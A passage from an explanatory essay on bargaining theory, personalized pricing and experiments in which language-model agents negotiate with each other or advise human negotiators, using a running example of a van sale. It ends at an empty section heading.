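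Even perfect information does not make up for this. If the seller and each buyer knew each other's limits and split the gains equally, as in Nash's bargaining solution, the prices would be $8,500, $9,250 and $10,000, and she would gain $1,250 on average. If the buyer could make the final offer and knew her limit, he would offer just over $8,000, whatever her advisor had learned about him. So a counterpart model is worth most to someone who can already dictate terms, such as a large employer or a company that sells subscriptions at a set price.

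*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a research summary on the site Microeconomic Insights, separates the advantage of setting the price from the advantage of having personal data, using a taxi app in Prague. Drivers on the app, Liftago, bid for each trip and riders choose among the bids. The study estimated riders' preferences from 1.9 million ride requests and simulated other ways of setting fares. If Liftago set one price for each trip itself, its profit would nearly triple and riders would lose about a third of their surplus. If it then personalized those prices, its profit would rise by another 8 percent and riders' surplus would fall by 2 to 3 percent, although 62.5 percent of riders would be better off. These simulations suggest that the power to set the price causes most of the harm to riders and that personal data adds fairly little.

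### When both sides keep secrets

So far the buyer has known that the seller would take anything above $8,000, but usually the seller hides her limit too. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied this case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two.

In the standard example, each person's value for the object is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both sides misstate their values. If the seller raises her asking price by a dollar, she gets 50 cents more on every sale that still happens but loses the buyers whose bids were just high enough before. A seller with value s balances these effects by asking for 2s/3 + 1/4. By the same reasoning, a buyer with value b bids 2b/3 + 1/12. His bid reaches her asking price only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

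Suppose both limits for a van could fall anywhere from $6,000 to $14,000. A seller with an $8,000 limit asks for $9,333, a buyer with a $12,000 limit bids $10,667, and they trade at $10,000. If the buyer's limit is $9,500 instead, he bids $9,000 and there is no sale, even though a sale would have created a $1,500 surplus. The average surplus in this equilibrium is 9/64 of the $8,000 range, which is 84 percent of the possible 1/6. The lost sales make up 44 percent of the sales that would have benefited both sides, but they are the ones that would have created the least surplus.

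Ausubel and colleagues point out that once the two see $9,333 and $9,000 on the table, they can work out that a deal would benefit both, but the rules forbid it. In real life they would keep talking, but if they had expected to, they would have misstated their limits even more at the start. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, an experimental study of these rules, found that people captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved roughly as the equilibrium predicts.

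No change of rules can recover all of the loss. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, if both people are free to refuse, each acts in their own interest, and nobody else puts in money. The proof covers any way of bargaining, including one where both sides report their limits in confidence to a broker.

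One arrangement does give both people a reason to be honest, but it needs a subsidy. An outsider asks both people for their limits. If the buyer's is higher, the buyer pays the figure the seller gave and the seller receives the figure the buyer gave. If the seller's limit is $8,000 and the buyer's is $12,000, the buyer pays $8,000, the seller receives $12,000, and each gains the full $4,000, while the outsider loses $4,000. Neither can improve their own price by lying, because each person's report affects only whether the sale happens and what the other one gets. In the 0 to 1 example, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that this subsidy must average at least 1/6, which is as much as the whole possible gain from trade. A broker who wants a profit makes things worse, since the most profitable rule allows a sale only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2.

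The theorem assumes that both limits are spread continuously over overlapping ranges, so nobody can be sure a deal exists. It does not cover the three-limit van, where everyone knows that the buyer can pay at least $9,000 and the seller would take $8,000. A fixed price of $8,500 would sell the van every time, and the seller loses sales only because she holds out for more. Later work has found other exceptions. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have, and show that fully efficient trade is then sometimes possible.

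Ausubel and colleagues also report that in a market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, doubling the number on each side cuts the lost gains from trade to roughly a quarter. An advisor that finds its user five more vans may therefore help both sides more than one that estimates a single seller's lowest acceptable price.

### Information that helps the other side

Some information benefits both people. Suppose a van is worth anywhere from $0 to $10,000 to its owner, depending on a condition that only she knows, and 50% more to any buyer. At a price of $6,000, only owners who value their vans below $6,000 will sell. Those vans are worth $3,000 to their owners on average and $4,500 to the buyer, so he would lose money on average. The same is true at every price, so no vans are sold, even though each sale could benefit both sides. The economist George Akerlof described this problem, and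 Ausubel and colleagues show that no other way of bargaining would help in a case like this one. Service records that reveal each van's condition would make the sales possible, so they are worth the entire gain from trade.

Information about the buyer's limit can help him too, if someone shares it in the right way. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that additional information can leave a seller with the profit she would make from a single price while buyers get the rest of the gains from trade. To apply their method to the van, suppose there are nine buyers, three each with limits of $9,000, $10,500 and $12,000, and a website that knows all the limits but tells the seller only which of two groups a buyer belongs to. The website puts all three $9,000 buyers in group A with one $10,500 buyer and one $12,000 buyer, and puts the other four in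 group B.

In group A, the seller can sell five vans at $9,000, gaining $1,000 on each, or two at $10,500, gaining $2,500 on each. She gains $5,000 either way, so she may as well ask for $9,000. In group B, her best price is $10,500. Every buyer now gets a van. The seller's average gain is still $1,667, and the buyers' average gain rises from $500 to $833.

An advisor that works for the seller has no reason to sort buyers like this. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that releases its data to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators. The company would have to put buyers with the same limit into different groups at random, so one buyer with a $12,000 limit pays $9,000 and another pays $10,500. Buyers would still have a reason to hide their limits from it.

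The best field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, which charges employers a monthly fee to recruit staff online. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) describes an experiment in which the company quoted randomly chosen prices to new customers. The researchers used the responses to estimate how much different kinds of firms would pay, then tested their recommended prices on a new sample. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, and the most profitable single price was $327. Personalized prices would raise expected profit by another 19 percent over that single price and reduce customers' total surplus. However, more than 60 percent of customers would pay less than $327, and these tended to be smaller firms.

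Dubé and Misra also simulated what would happen if the company could use only some of its data. Every version left customers with less total surplus than the single price did, and several left them worse off than personalized pricing with all the data. So limiting what a seller knows does not reliably protect buyers. Comparing personalized prices with the single price of $327 also makes them look better for customers than comparing them with the $99 customers paid before the research showed the company how much it was giving up. The customers were firms that could only accept or refuse the price, so the figures apply more to advisors that help companies set prices than to two people haggling.

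### Buyers who adapt

A buyer with a $12,000 limit who opens at $8,500 now faces a price that leaves him no gain. If he opens at $8,000, the seller's advisor treats him like any other buyer, she asks for $10,500, and he gains $1,500. Once buyers learn this, on their own or from their advisors, nobody opens at $8,500. The seller's price then returns to $10,500, and she gains nothing from the inference. An advisor that learned its likelihoods from older sales might take a while to adjust.

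Delay is harder to fake than some other signals. Ausubel and colleagues explain that a buyer who turns down an acceptable price and waits gives credible evidence of a low limit, because buyers with more to gain lose more by waiting. If advisors make it easy to disguise messages and opening offers, delay may be one of the few signals people can still trust. Deals would then take longer and waste more of the surplus, though this is a theoretical prediction that no one has observed.

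Advisors on both sides can also estimate an item's value differently, which can prevent a deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer who each use an AI delegate with its own estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer. Suppose both delegates follow the same fairness rule, that the buyer should keep 20 percent of the item's value. The seller's delegate estimates that the van is worth $12,000 to the buyer and sets a price of $9,600. The buyer's delegate estimates $11,000 and will pay no more than $8,800. They fail to trade despite using the same rule, although both the buyer and the seller would have been better off with a price of $8,500 than with no deal.

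Proof can help if it covers the point in dispute. A certificate that the seller's delegate followed its 20 percent rule would not settle this disagreement, because the delegates differ about the van's value. Evidence of what her delegate knows about the van might settle it by raising the buyer's estimate. Certifying the rule helps when the buyer worries that the seller will exploit him. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who cannot check the seller's rule demands at least 25 percent of the value, and the seller remains free to charge whatever earns her the most. With proof available, she commits to the more restrained price and he lowers his demand to 5 percent. Her payoff rises by 29 percent before the cost of the proof.

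Sellers may offer too little proof because they do not benefit when it saves buyers from having to check. They may also offer too much if the proof mainly makes high prices look justified.

The deal fails because Xie's delegates are bound by their instructions. People with advisors can still talk to each other. A buyer whose advisor suggests a ceiling of $8,800 can ask the seller why she wants $9,600, learn that she has just replaced the gearbox, and pay $9,200. He can do that only if he treats the ceiling as an estimate rather than a rule.

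## Whether knowing the other side leads to a better deal

A buyer who learns how much the seller stands to gain may use that figure to push for a better price, as the theory assumes, or may decide that the split is unfair and walk away. In experiments with people, information changes both what negotiators ask for and how often they agree. Language models, by contrast, can know exactly what the other side wants and still gain nothing from that knowledge.

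### Who knows the prizes

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) measured how much each bargainer's knowledge matters. Pairs of players had to divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a cash prize. The prize was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. Pairs that did not agree in time got nothing. Some players knew only their own prize, and others knew both. In some pairs, both players also knew what information the other had.

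Nash's solution gives each player 50 of the 100 tickets, whatever the prizes are. A player can only win or lose, so his chance of winning fully measures his gain, and a larger prize only changes the units of that gain. Players who want equal expected winnings would instead give 80 tickets to the player with the $5 prize and 20 to the player with the $20 prize, so that each can expect $4.

When the $5 player did not know about the $20 prize, most pairs divided the tickets about evenly. When he did know, agreements moved toward equal money. Whether the $20 player knew about the $5 prize mattered much less. Knowing the other prize gave the $5 player an argument but no new threat. Pairs also failed to agree more often when he knew both prizes and the $20 player couldn't be sure that he did. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, consolidated the earlier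 findings with another experiment in the same series. Crawford (2013), in a set of lecture slides titled *Behavioural Economics*, still described the questions that such experiments raise for bargaining theory as unresolved.

An advisor could have a similar effect on the van sale. If it tells the buyer that at $11,000 the seller gains $3,000 and he gains only $1,000, he may refuse a price he would otherwise have accepted. Refusing could save him $500 or lose him the van. This comparison is of little use to the seller, who has no reason to bring it up.

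### Resisting the first offer

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First Offers as Anchors*, studied how negotiators can use information to defend against the other side's first offer. In three experiments, pairs bargained over a price, either face to face or by email. Whichever side made the first offer got the better deal, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. But the advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information that pointed away from that offer, whether the opener's alternatives to a deal, the opener's reservation price, or its own target.

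Their explanation is that a high opening price brings to mind reasons the item might be worth that much. A buyer who hears $13,500 thinks about the van's new tires and low mileage. If he instead asks what a dealer would pay the seller, he thinks of figures closer to $8,000.

The basic anchoring effect has held up well. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the first offer and the outcome, so first offers accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in outcomes. But Loschelder, Trötschel and colleagues (2016), in *The Information-Anchoring Model of First Offers*, found that making the first offer can backfire when there are several issues and the offer reveals the opener's priorities. For example, if a buyer and seller both want a van handed over by Friday and the seller's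 first offer shows this, the buyer can pretend that agreeing to Friday is a favor to her.

### Thinking like the other side

Knowing a counterpart's interests can also reveal a deal that neither side had seen. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) used a negotiation over a gas station in which the seller's lowest price was above the buyer's highest, so no deal on price alone was possible. But the seller would need a job later and the buyer needed people to run the station, so a lower price plus a job could satisfy both.

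In one experiment, buyers told to imagine what the seller was thinking reached a deal 76 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for buyers told to imagine what the seller was feeling and 39 percent for buyers told to concentrate on their own role. In another experiment by the same researchers, over a job offer with several issues, imagining the other side's thoughts helped negotiators find joint gains and claim a good share of them. Empathy helped less and sometimes reduced a negotiator's own profit.

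These buyers may not have understood the seller any better. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) ran 25 experiments and found no consistent evidence that imagining another person's perspective makes people better at judging what that person thinks, feels or prefers. Asking the person did make them more accurate. The buyers in the gas station case may have done better because they looked harder for a trade or asked more questions. If so, an advisor might help as much by suggesting a question as by estimating what the other side wants.

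### A car deal with ten terms

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the information that an advisor tries to infer. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-235B bargained as the buyer and seller of a car. They had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, down payment, warranty and trade-in value of the buyer's old car. In each trial, randomly drawn weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. Each side's score ran from 0, for the worst deal within its permitted range, to 1, for its ideal deal.

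An informed agent received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers instructed it never to give up anything the other side badly needed without demanding something in return. They ran 100 negotiations for each of four conditions.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Sum of scores | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
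| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised the sum of their scores by less than 5 percent. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The list did not raise the seller's own score, which fell by 0.044, though that drop is less than twice the standard error and could be chance. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070, while the seller's fell by 0.016.

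The researchers compare these results with an ideal negotiator who uses the list to push the other side down to the least it would accept. In theory, only someone who can make a final offer can do this, and neither agent could make one. But the list should help even bargainers who split gains evenly, because it shows them which terms to trade. The informed seller also fell short of this easier standard.

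### Concessions that earned nothing

The agents had noticed the list. Another language model read the reasoning each agent wrote before its messages and recorded what the agent believed the counterpart wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and which way the counterpart wanted it to go. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70 percent of the time. One of them noted before any offer that the seller wanted a higher price, a sedan and annual service. Since the agents had the answers in their instructions, this accuracy mainly shows that they paid attention. Agents without the list also did better than chance, using only the conversation.

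To find out what happened to this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues compared each new offer with the agent's previous one, using two measures:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms the agent believes the counterpart cares about

own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's own most important terms

Here Δ is the change in a term, rescaled so that the term's permitted range runs from 0 to 1. The value of d is +1 if the agent believes the counterpart wants the term higher and −1 if lower, and s is +1 if the agent itself wants the term higher and −1 if lower.

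Suppose the van seller cares most about the price and about selling without a warranty, and she believes the buyer wants the van soon. If the delivery date can vary by 20 days, bringing it forward by six gives Δ = −0.3 and a concession of 0.3. If the price can vary by $6,000 and she raises hers by $600 in the same offer, her own gain, averaged over price and warranty, is (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05, so she gets something in return for the earlier delivery. If she leaves the price unchanged, her own gain is zero and she gets nothing in return.

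The agents mostly gave things away, typically gaining almost nothing or losing value in offers that included a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. Sellers moved their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers tended to hold back on what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek buyers were more accommodating.

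When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers could have charged more for giving way, but when they gave up a preferred car model or interior, the final price was on average within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way.

In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. The agents therefore behaved much like people who receive a first offer and forget to think about the other side's limit, although some of the agents had the other side's priorities in their instructions.

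Cosentino and colleagues then had each agent fill in a template before every offer, choosing something to concede and something to demand and writing the exchange as "I'll give them this if they give me that". Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals were no closer to the best available ones. One exchange shows why. The buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both trades were sensible, but the seller's did not build on the buyer's.

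The agents may have been generous partly because their instructions stressed that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than the worst acceptable one was better than none. But chatbots with no such instructions seem to behave similarly. Drawing on his experience teaching negotiation to law students, Golann (2026) reports in *An Essay on Whether We Can Train Bots* that untrained bots volunteer sensitive information, open generously and concede without getting anything back. His students found that they could get unreasonably good terms by being competitive.

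### Business students against GPT-5

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025, and some stronger models do better. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on exercises adapted from business school courses, and compared them with students who were finishing a negotiation course.

In one exercise, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. Pairs of students averaged 87 percent of the largest possible surplus. When two copies of the same model negotiated, GPT-5 achieved 96 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 95 percent. GPT-5.2 achieved 92 percent, which was not significantly different from the students' result. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 each achieved about 80 percent, significantly worse than the students. Opus 4.5 is newer than GPT-5, so a newer model is not necessarily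 better at finding joint gains.

Students also negotiated directly against GPT-5. In the sale of a small property, where they negotiated only the price, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 percent of the $200,000 surplus, or about $120,500, over 68 negotiations. The students were always the sellers, so the gap may partly reflect their role. In a second job negotiation with several terms, the students got 53.8 percent and GPT-5 got 46.2 percent, but with only 40 negotiations, that difference could easily be due to chance. These students had just received a lesson on trading across issues, which may help explain why they did about as well as GPT-5.

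GPT-5 was a delegate in both exercises, so the results don't show what a student advised by GPT-5 would get. They do suggest that its price offers would be worth considering for someone who bargains about as well as a trained student.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether tracking the counterpart is enough. Before each message, a model filled in a private summary of the offers so far and the other side's likely priorities and apparent limits, marking each entry as stated or guessed. With this summary alone, 3 of 12 models found significantly more joint gains when negotiating with copies of themselves. When the models also had to write a plan for the round, with a goal, possible trades and a draft offer, 6 of the 12 did. Claude Opus 4.5 increased its share of the possible surplus from 80 to 90 percent with both steps but barely improved with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the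 opposite pattern, so the advantage of planning varies by model.

The planning step resembles the template that failed in the car negotiations, but it also gave the model its previous plan and the counterpart's best offer so far, and instructed it to change tactics if the last round had not moved the other side. The extra text made some models worse at valuing deals. In negotiations with several issues, the share of deals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued correctly for its own side fell from 80 to 57 percent, while GPT-5.2 valued every deal correctly with or without the extra steps. A user who asks an advisor which of two packages is better should therefore check the arithmetic, at least with weaker models.

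A program can also calculate its move from its estimates of what the other players value. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote such a program for a colored-chip game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*. It keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might have. For each trade it could propose, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that someone would accept, then proposes the trade with the highest result. When others accept or refuse an offer, it rules out any values that are inconsistent with their choice.

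Groups of these programs achieved 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains, depending on the number of chip colors. The programs made aggressive proposals that others often rejected. With three colors, people averaged 59 percent and language models reached up to 62 percent. Of the two language models, both from 2024, GPT-4o did about as well as people overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Good estimates did lead to better deals in this game, but the program knew the exact rules and the range the chip values came from. A van seller's advisor doesn't know how the buyer decides or how many more offers he will make.

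### Holding out and losing deals

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies which tactics work when haggling over a single price. Five models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3) bargained with each other and with copies of themselves over 600 products, in 15,000 negotiations.

The model o3 got the best results. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly, giving up over half of its remaining room in a typical round. It kept 77 percent of the surplus and closed 96 percent of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, got only 24 percent of the surplus and closed the fewest deals of any buyer, at 86 percent. So o3 didn't lose deals by opening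 high, and conceding early didn't help Gemini close them. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of one tactic. It is also weak evidence about people, who may walk away from an opening of three times the seller's limit.

The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus in most cases. Against GPT-4.1, for example, the smaller model's share as a seller rose from 33 to 61 percent. But the proportion of possible deals that the larger model closed as a seller fell from 97 to 49 percent.

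That loss outweighed the gain, because the larger model kept at most about 68 percent of the surplus in the deals it closed and at most about 34 percent of what was available across all its negotiations, compared with about 38 percent before training. The smaller model had been so poor at closing deals as a buyer that training helped it both close more of them and get better prices.

In the second stage, the models practiced against GPT-4.1 and received a numerical reward after each negotiation. The larger model's closing rate as a seller rose to 99 percent, but its surplus share fell back to 40 percent, almost exactly where it had started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the part of the reward that depended on the model's surplus share. That part was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting a loss, but positive for any profitable deal, so the models learned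 to close deals.

### What the user has to do with the estimate

All of these AI agents were delegates that had to turn their own knowledge into offers. With an advisor, the person makes the offers, and the human experiments suggest that even a rough estimate can help. If the van seller opens at $13,500 and the buyer's advisor estimates that she would probably accept about $8,000, he is considering the same kind of information that canceled the first-offer advantage in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. Those experiments did not use AI, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over. A wrong estimate could also act as an anchor. If the advisor wrongly puts the seller's limit at $10,500, the buyer may never offer less.

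An advisor needs a rule to turn its estimate of the other side's limit into an offer, and that rule can carry errors in the estimate into the offer. Golann found that telling a bot to open outside the zone of possible agreement without being extreme wasn't enough, and that he had to give it a formula, such as opening 25 percent above the estimated top of the zone. With that formula, a $1,200 error in the estimate of the buyer's limit shifts the van seller's opening price by $1,500. A user who sees only the suggested price can't tell how much of it comes from the estimate and how much from the rule.

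An advisor built on a model that concedes too freely may suggest the same to its user, so its advice about concessions needs more care. Suppose it correctly infers that the buyer needs the van by Friday and proposes offering Friday delivery as a sign of goodwill. This costs the seller $100 in car hire and earns her nothing, although the buyer would have paid up to $600 for it. She can avoid this by asking what she should get in return before she sends the message. The failure of the give-and-take template suggests that writing down a trade isn't enough, so she also has to read the buyer's answer and build on it.

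The user also knows things that determine how hard to push. Suppose the seller has two plans for dividing the $4,000 surplus. An accommodating plan gets her 40 percent of it and closes 97 percent of the time, for an average gain of $1,552. A tougher plan gets her 60 percent but closes only 49 percent of the time, for an average of $1,176. If this is her only buyer, the accommodating plan is better. If she can try again with a similar buyer next week when the first sale falls through, and waiting costs her little, the tougher plan averages about $1,776 over the two attempts and the accommodating one about $1,599. An advisor can't determine which case applies from the buyer's messages alone, so she has to tell it whether anyone else has called about the van.

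## What changes when people negotiate with an AI assistant

An advisor changes a deal only if its user acts on the advice. The van seller may send a suggested message word for word, soften it or ignore it, and the buyer responds to whatever she sends. Few experiments have studied people negotiating with an advisor's help, and fewer still have given that help to only one side.

### Help for one side

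In *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2019) tested an AI negotiation advisor before modern chatbots existed. They paired crowd workers as the buyer and seller of an item from a real Craigslist listing and gave help only to the seller. Although they called their system a coach, it acted as an advisor, suggesting tactics before the seller wrote each reply. At each turn, the system predicted which tactics sellers tend to use, such as offering free delivery. It kept those that raised its estimate of the seller's chance of a good price, then showed the seller examples from earlier negotiations.

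Sellers with this help made 59 percent more profit. They also reached agreement more often than sellers who had a written tutorial or no help. Prices rise by a much smaller percentage than profits. If the van seller's gain over her $8,000 limit rose from $1,000 to $1,590, the buyer would pay $9,590 instead of $9,000, about 7 percent more. Still, the extra $590 would come entirely from him. The workers were playing roles, and real buyers spending their own money might resist harder.

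Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation, reported larger effects in 2024 from an experiment in which 120 senior executives simulated business deals. He described it in *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an episode of his podcast, AI meets Negotiation Expertise. The executives who had AI took a 2.5-hour training session on prompting ChatGPT for negotiation, then spent 60 minutes using it to guess the other side's interests, rehearse the conversation and plan answers to objections. During the 35-minute negotiation, they could consult ChatGPT only in one three-minute timeout, so the experiment mostly tested AI as a way to prepare.

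When only the buyer had ChatGPT, buyers did 48.2 percent better than the sellers they faced. When only the seller had it, sellers did 40.6 percent better than the buyers. When both had it, the gap shrank to 2.2 percent, and joint gains were 84.4 percent higher than when neither had it.

The 48.2 percent is the gap between the buyer's and seller's gains in the same deal, so it overstates how much ChatGPT helped the buyer. If the van's surplus stays at $4,000 and the buyer gets 48.2 percent more of it than the seller, he gains $2,388, she gains $1,612, and the price is $9,612. His gain is 19 percent larger than it would be with an even split.

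The rise in joint gains is harder to believe. Joint gains can grow by 84.4 percent only if the pairs without AI achieved at most 54 percent of what was possible. The business students who negotiated a job offer in *PieArena* achieved 87 percent. Executives might do much worse in a harder exercise, but at least 46 percent is a lot for experienced negotiators to miss. The 120 executives also made only 60 pairs, or about 15 per condition if Rana divided them evenly among the four conditions, so a few unusual deals could move the averages a lot. Some of the benefit may have come from the training and the hour of preparation rather than from ChatGPT's ideas.

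Rana's explanation is that people who have already explored many possible deals with a chatbot can find a good one without revealing much to each other, though he calls this a theory that needs more study. His accounts conflict on whether people share less information. In the interview he said that pairs with two-sided assistance did, but a list of findings he presented in another episode, *The Future of Negotiation*, includes a 28.7 percent increase in information sharing. He also advises sales and procurement teams on preparing with AI, so he has a commercial interest in the result. The direction of his findings on one-sided assistance is plausible and agrees with the Craigslist experiment, but the percentages are too uncertain to apply to other negotiations.

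### Advice that users changed or ignored

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues studied AI advice given during bargaining rather than before it. Their 243 participants, in groups of three, played three chip-trading games, one with access to an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate. On each turn, players could use the tool or act alone. All three tools ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In earlier simulations, groups of only these AI agents achieved about 60 percent of the possible gain, compared with 54 percent for groups of people without AI in a previous study.

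| Tool available to the group | Change in share of possible gain | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Testing three tools makes a fluke more likely, and the last column corrects for that. After the correction, even the delegate's gain did not have a p-value below 0.05, the usual cutoff.

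The advisor's estimated benefit was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from about 7 points worse than no AI to 8 points better, so a gain as large as the delegate's is still possible. The delegate's estimated gain may be too high. Adding it to the 54 percent baseline gives about 62 percent, more than the all-AI groups achieved, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their offers. The people without AI also came from the earlier study, and Zhu and colleagues warn that recruits may have changed since.

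In the advisor games, players asked for help with 55 percent of their own offers but only 29 percent of their replies to other people's. When they asked for an offer, they sent the suggestion unchanged 71 percent of the time, so roughly four in ten offers in these games came entirely from the AI. They made 49 percent of the suggestions they edited smaller and 37 percent larger. The coach had less influence. Only 31 percent of users changed an offer after reading its feedback, and players kept their first decision to accept or reject a trade 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

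Zhu and colleagues call this the human filter and use it to explain why the advisor helped so little. In the advisor games, trades that began with an AI offer did create more value, averaging 3.20 compared with 2.68 for offers players made alone. But players chose when to ask for help, so they may have asked when better trades were available.

The filter explains only part of the difference between the advisor and delegate games. Successful AI offers created almost as much value in the advisor games as in the delegate games, where they averaged 3.29. The difference was larger for offers people made without AI, which averaged 3.11 in the delegate games. Groups also completed fewer trades in the advisor games, 4.0 per game compared with 4.3. Based on the number of trades multiplied by their average value, having fewer trades seems to account for about half of the difference in total gain.

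Time pressure may have made the advisor look worse than it would in ordinary use. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the AI took about 10.6 seconds to respond. Players using the advisor then had to read its suggestion and decide whether to edit it, while the delegate acted without that step. In ordinary use, someone selling a van by text message can usually take an hour to answer.

Some of the edits may have been sensible for reasons the game didn't measure. Zhu and colleagues note that a balanced swap can signal that someone is trustworthy, which matters if the players will deal with each other again. That signal has little value in a single game with strangers.

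### Players who went without

In the most surprising result, people who never used the delegate for an offer in games where it was available gained 21.8 percent of the possible total, compared with 17.9 percent for the average player in the earlier games without AI. Zhu and colleagues report this as a 21.6 percent benefit to unassisted players. These players also did slightly better than those who used the delegate, who gained 20.1 percent. If the benefit is real, one person's AI can leave others better off, perhaps by proposing larger trades that suit everyone.

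But the players who went without the delegate chose to, and they may have been good bargainers who would have done well anyway. In the advisor games, almost as many successful trades began with an AI offer as in the delegate games, and those trades were nearly as valuable. If AI offers helped everyone, people who ignored the advisor should have gained too, but they did slightly worse than the baseline. The delegate result also had an adjusted p-value of 0.16, so chance could explain much of it.

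The experiment can't measure a one-sided advantage because all three players in each game had access to the same tool. To measure one, the researchers would have to give the tool to one randomly chosen player and compare that player's gains with those of the other two. Players who went without help had turned it down, whereas a van buyer who doesn't know that the seller has an advisor has made no such choice. The players also couldn't see who was using AI, and people may bargain differently once they know.

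### Seeing where agreement is likely

An advisor can also show users its model of the counterpart and let them choose the offer. *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested this with 32 people who played tenants negotiating a lease. The landlord was GPT-4, instructed to get the best terms it could. Each issue, such as which utilities the rent included, had seven options, and the tenant saw only their own score for each option.

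The display had a row for each issue and highlighted in green the options the landlord would probably accept and the tenant would want. At the start, every option had the same probability. After each proposal, the program gave a weight of up to 0.8 to the option the landlord had just proposed, 0.4 to the options next to it and 0.1 to the rest. If a consistent landlord proposed the fourth of the seven options, the weights would add up to 2, so the fourth option would have a probability of 40 percent, its neighbors 20 percent each, and the other four 5 percent each. Further adjustments reduced the probability of options outside the range of the landlord's past proposals and gave less weight to erratic behavior.

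Without the display, the tenants' scores stayed steady with one or three issues, then fell sharply with five and again with seven. With the display, their scores did not drop significantly. The tenants also felt less rushed, though the conversations took longer. Their gains did not come at the landlord's expense, partly because every issue had room for joint gains. For example, all-inclusive rent gave the tenant 110 points and the landlord 20, while the next option down, rent covering all utilities and cleaning, gave them 100 and 35, for a higher combined score. A van sale negotiated only on price has no room for joint gains.

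Every participant negotiated four times without the display and then four times with it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people could not unlearn what they had learned from the display. That is a fair concern, but the fixed order means that practice may explain part of the improvement. A control group that negotiated eight times without the display would have shown how much.

The counterpart was also a language model, so the study is better evidence of how people use the display than of how the other side reacts. A human landlord who knew about the display could try to exploit it by opening with an extreme offer. The program treats an offer as evidence of what the landlord will accept, so the highlighted area would shift toward the landlord's preferred terms.

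### Advice among rivals

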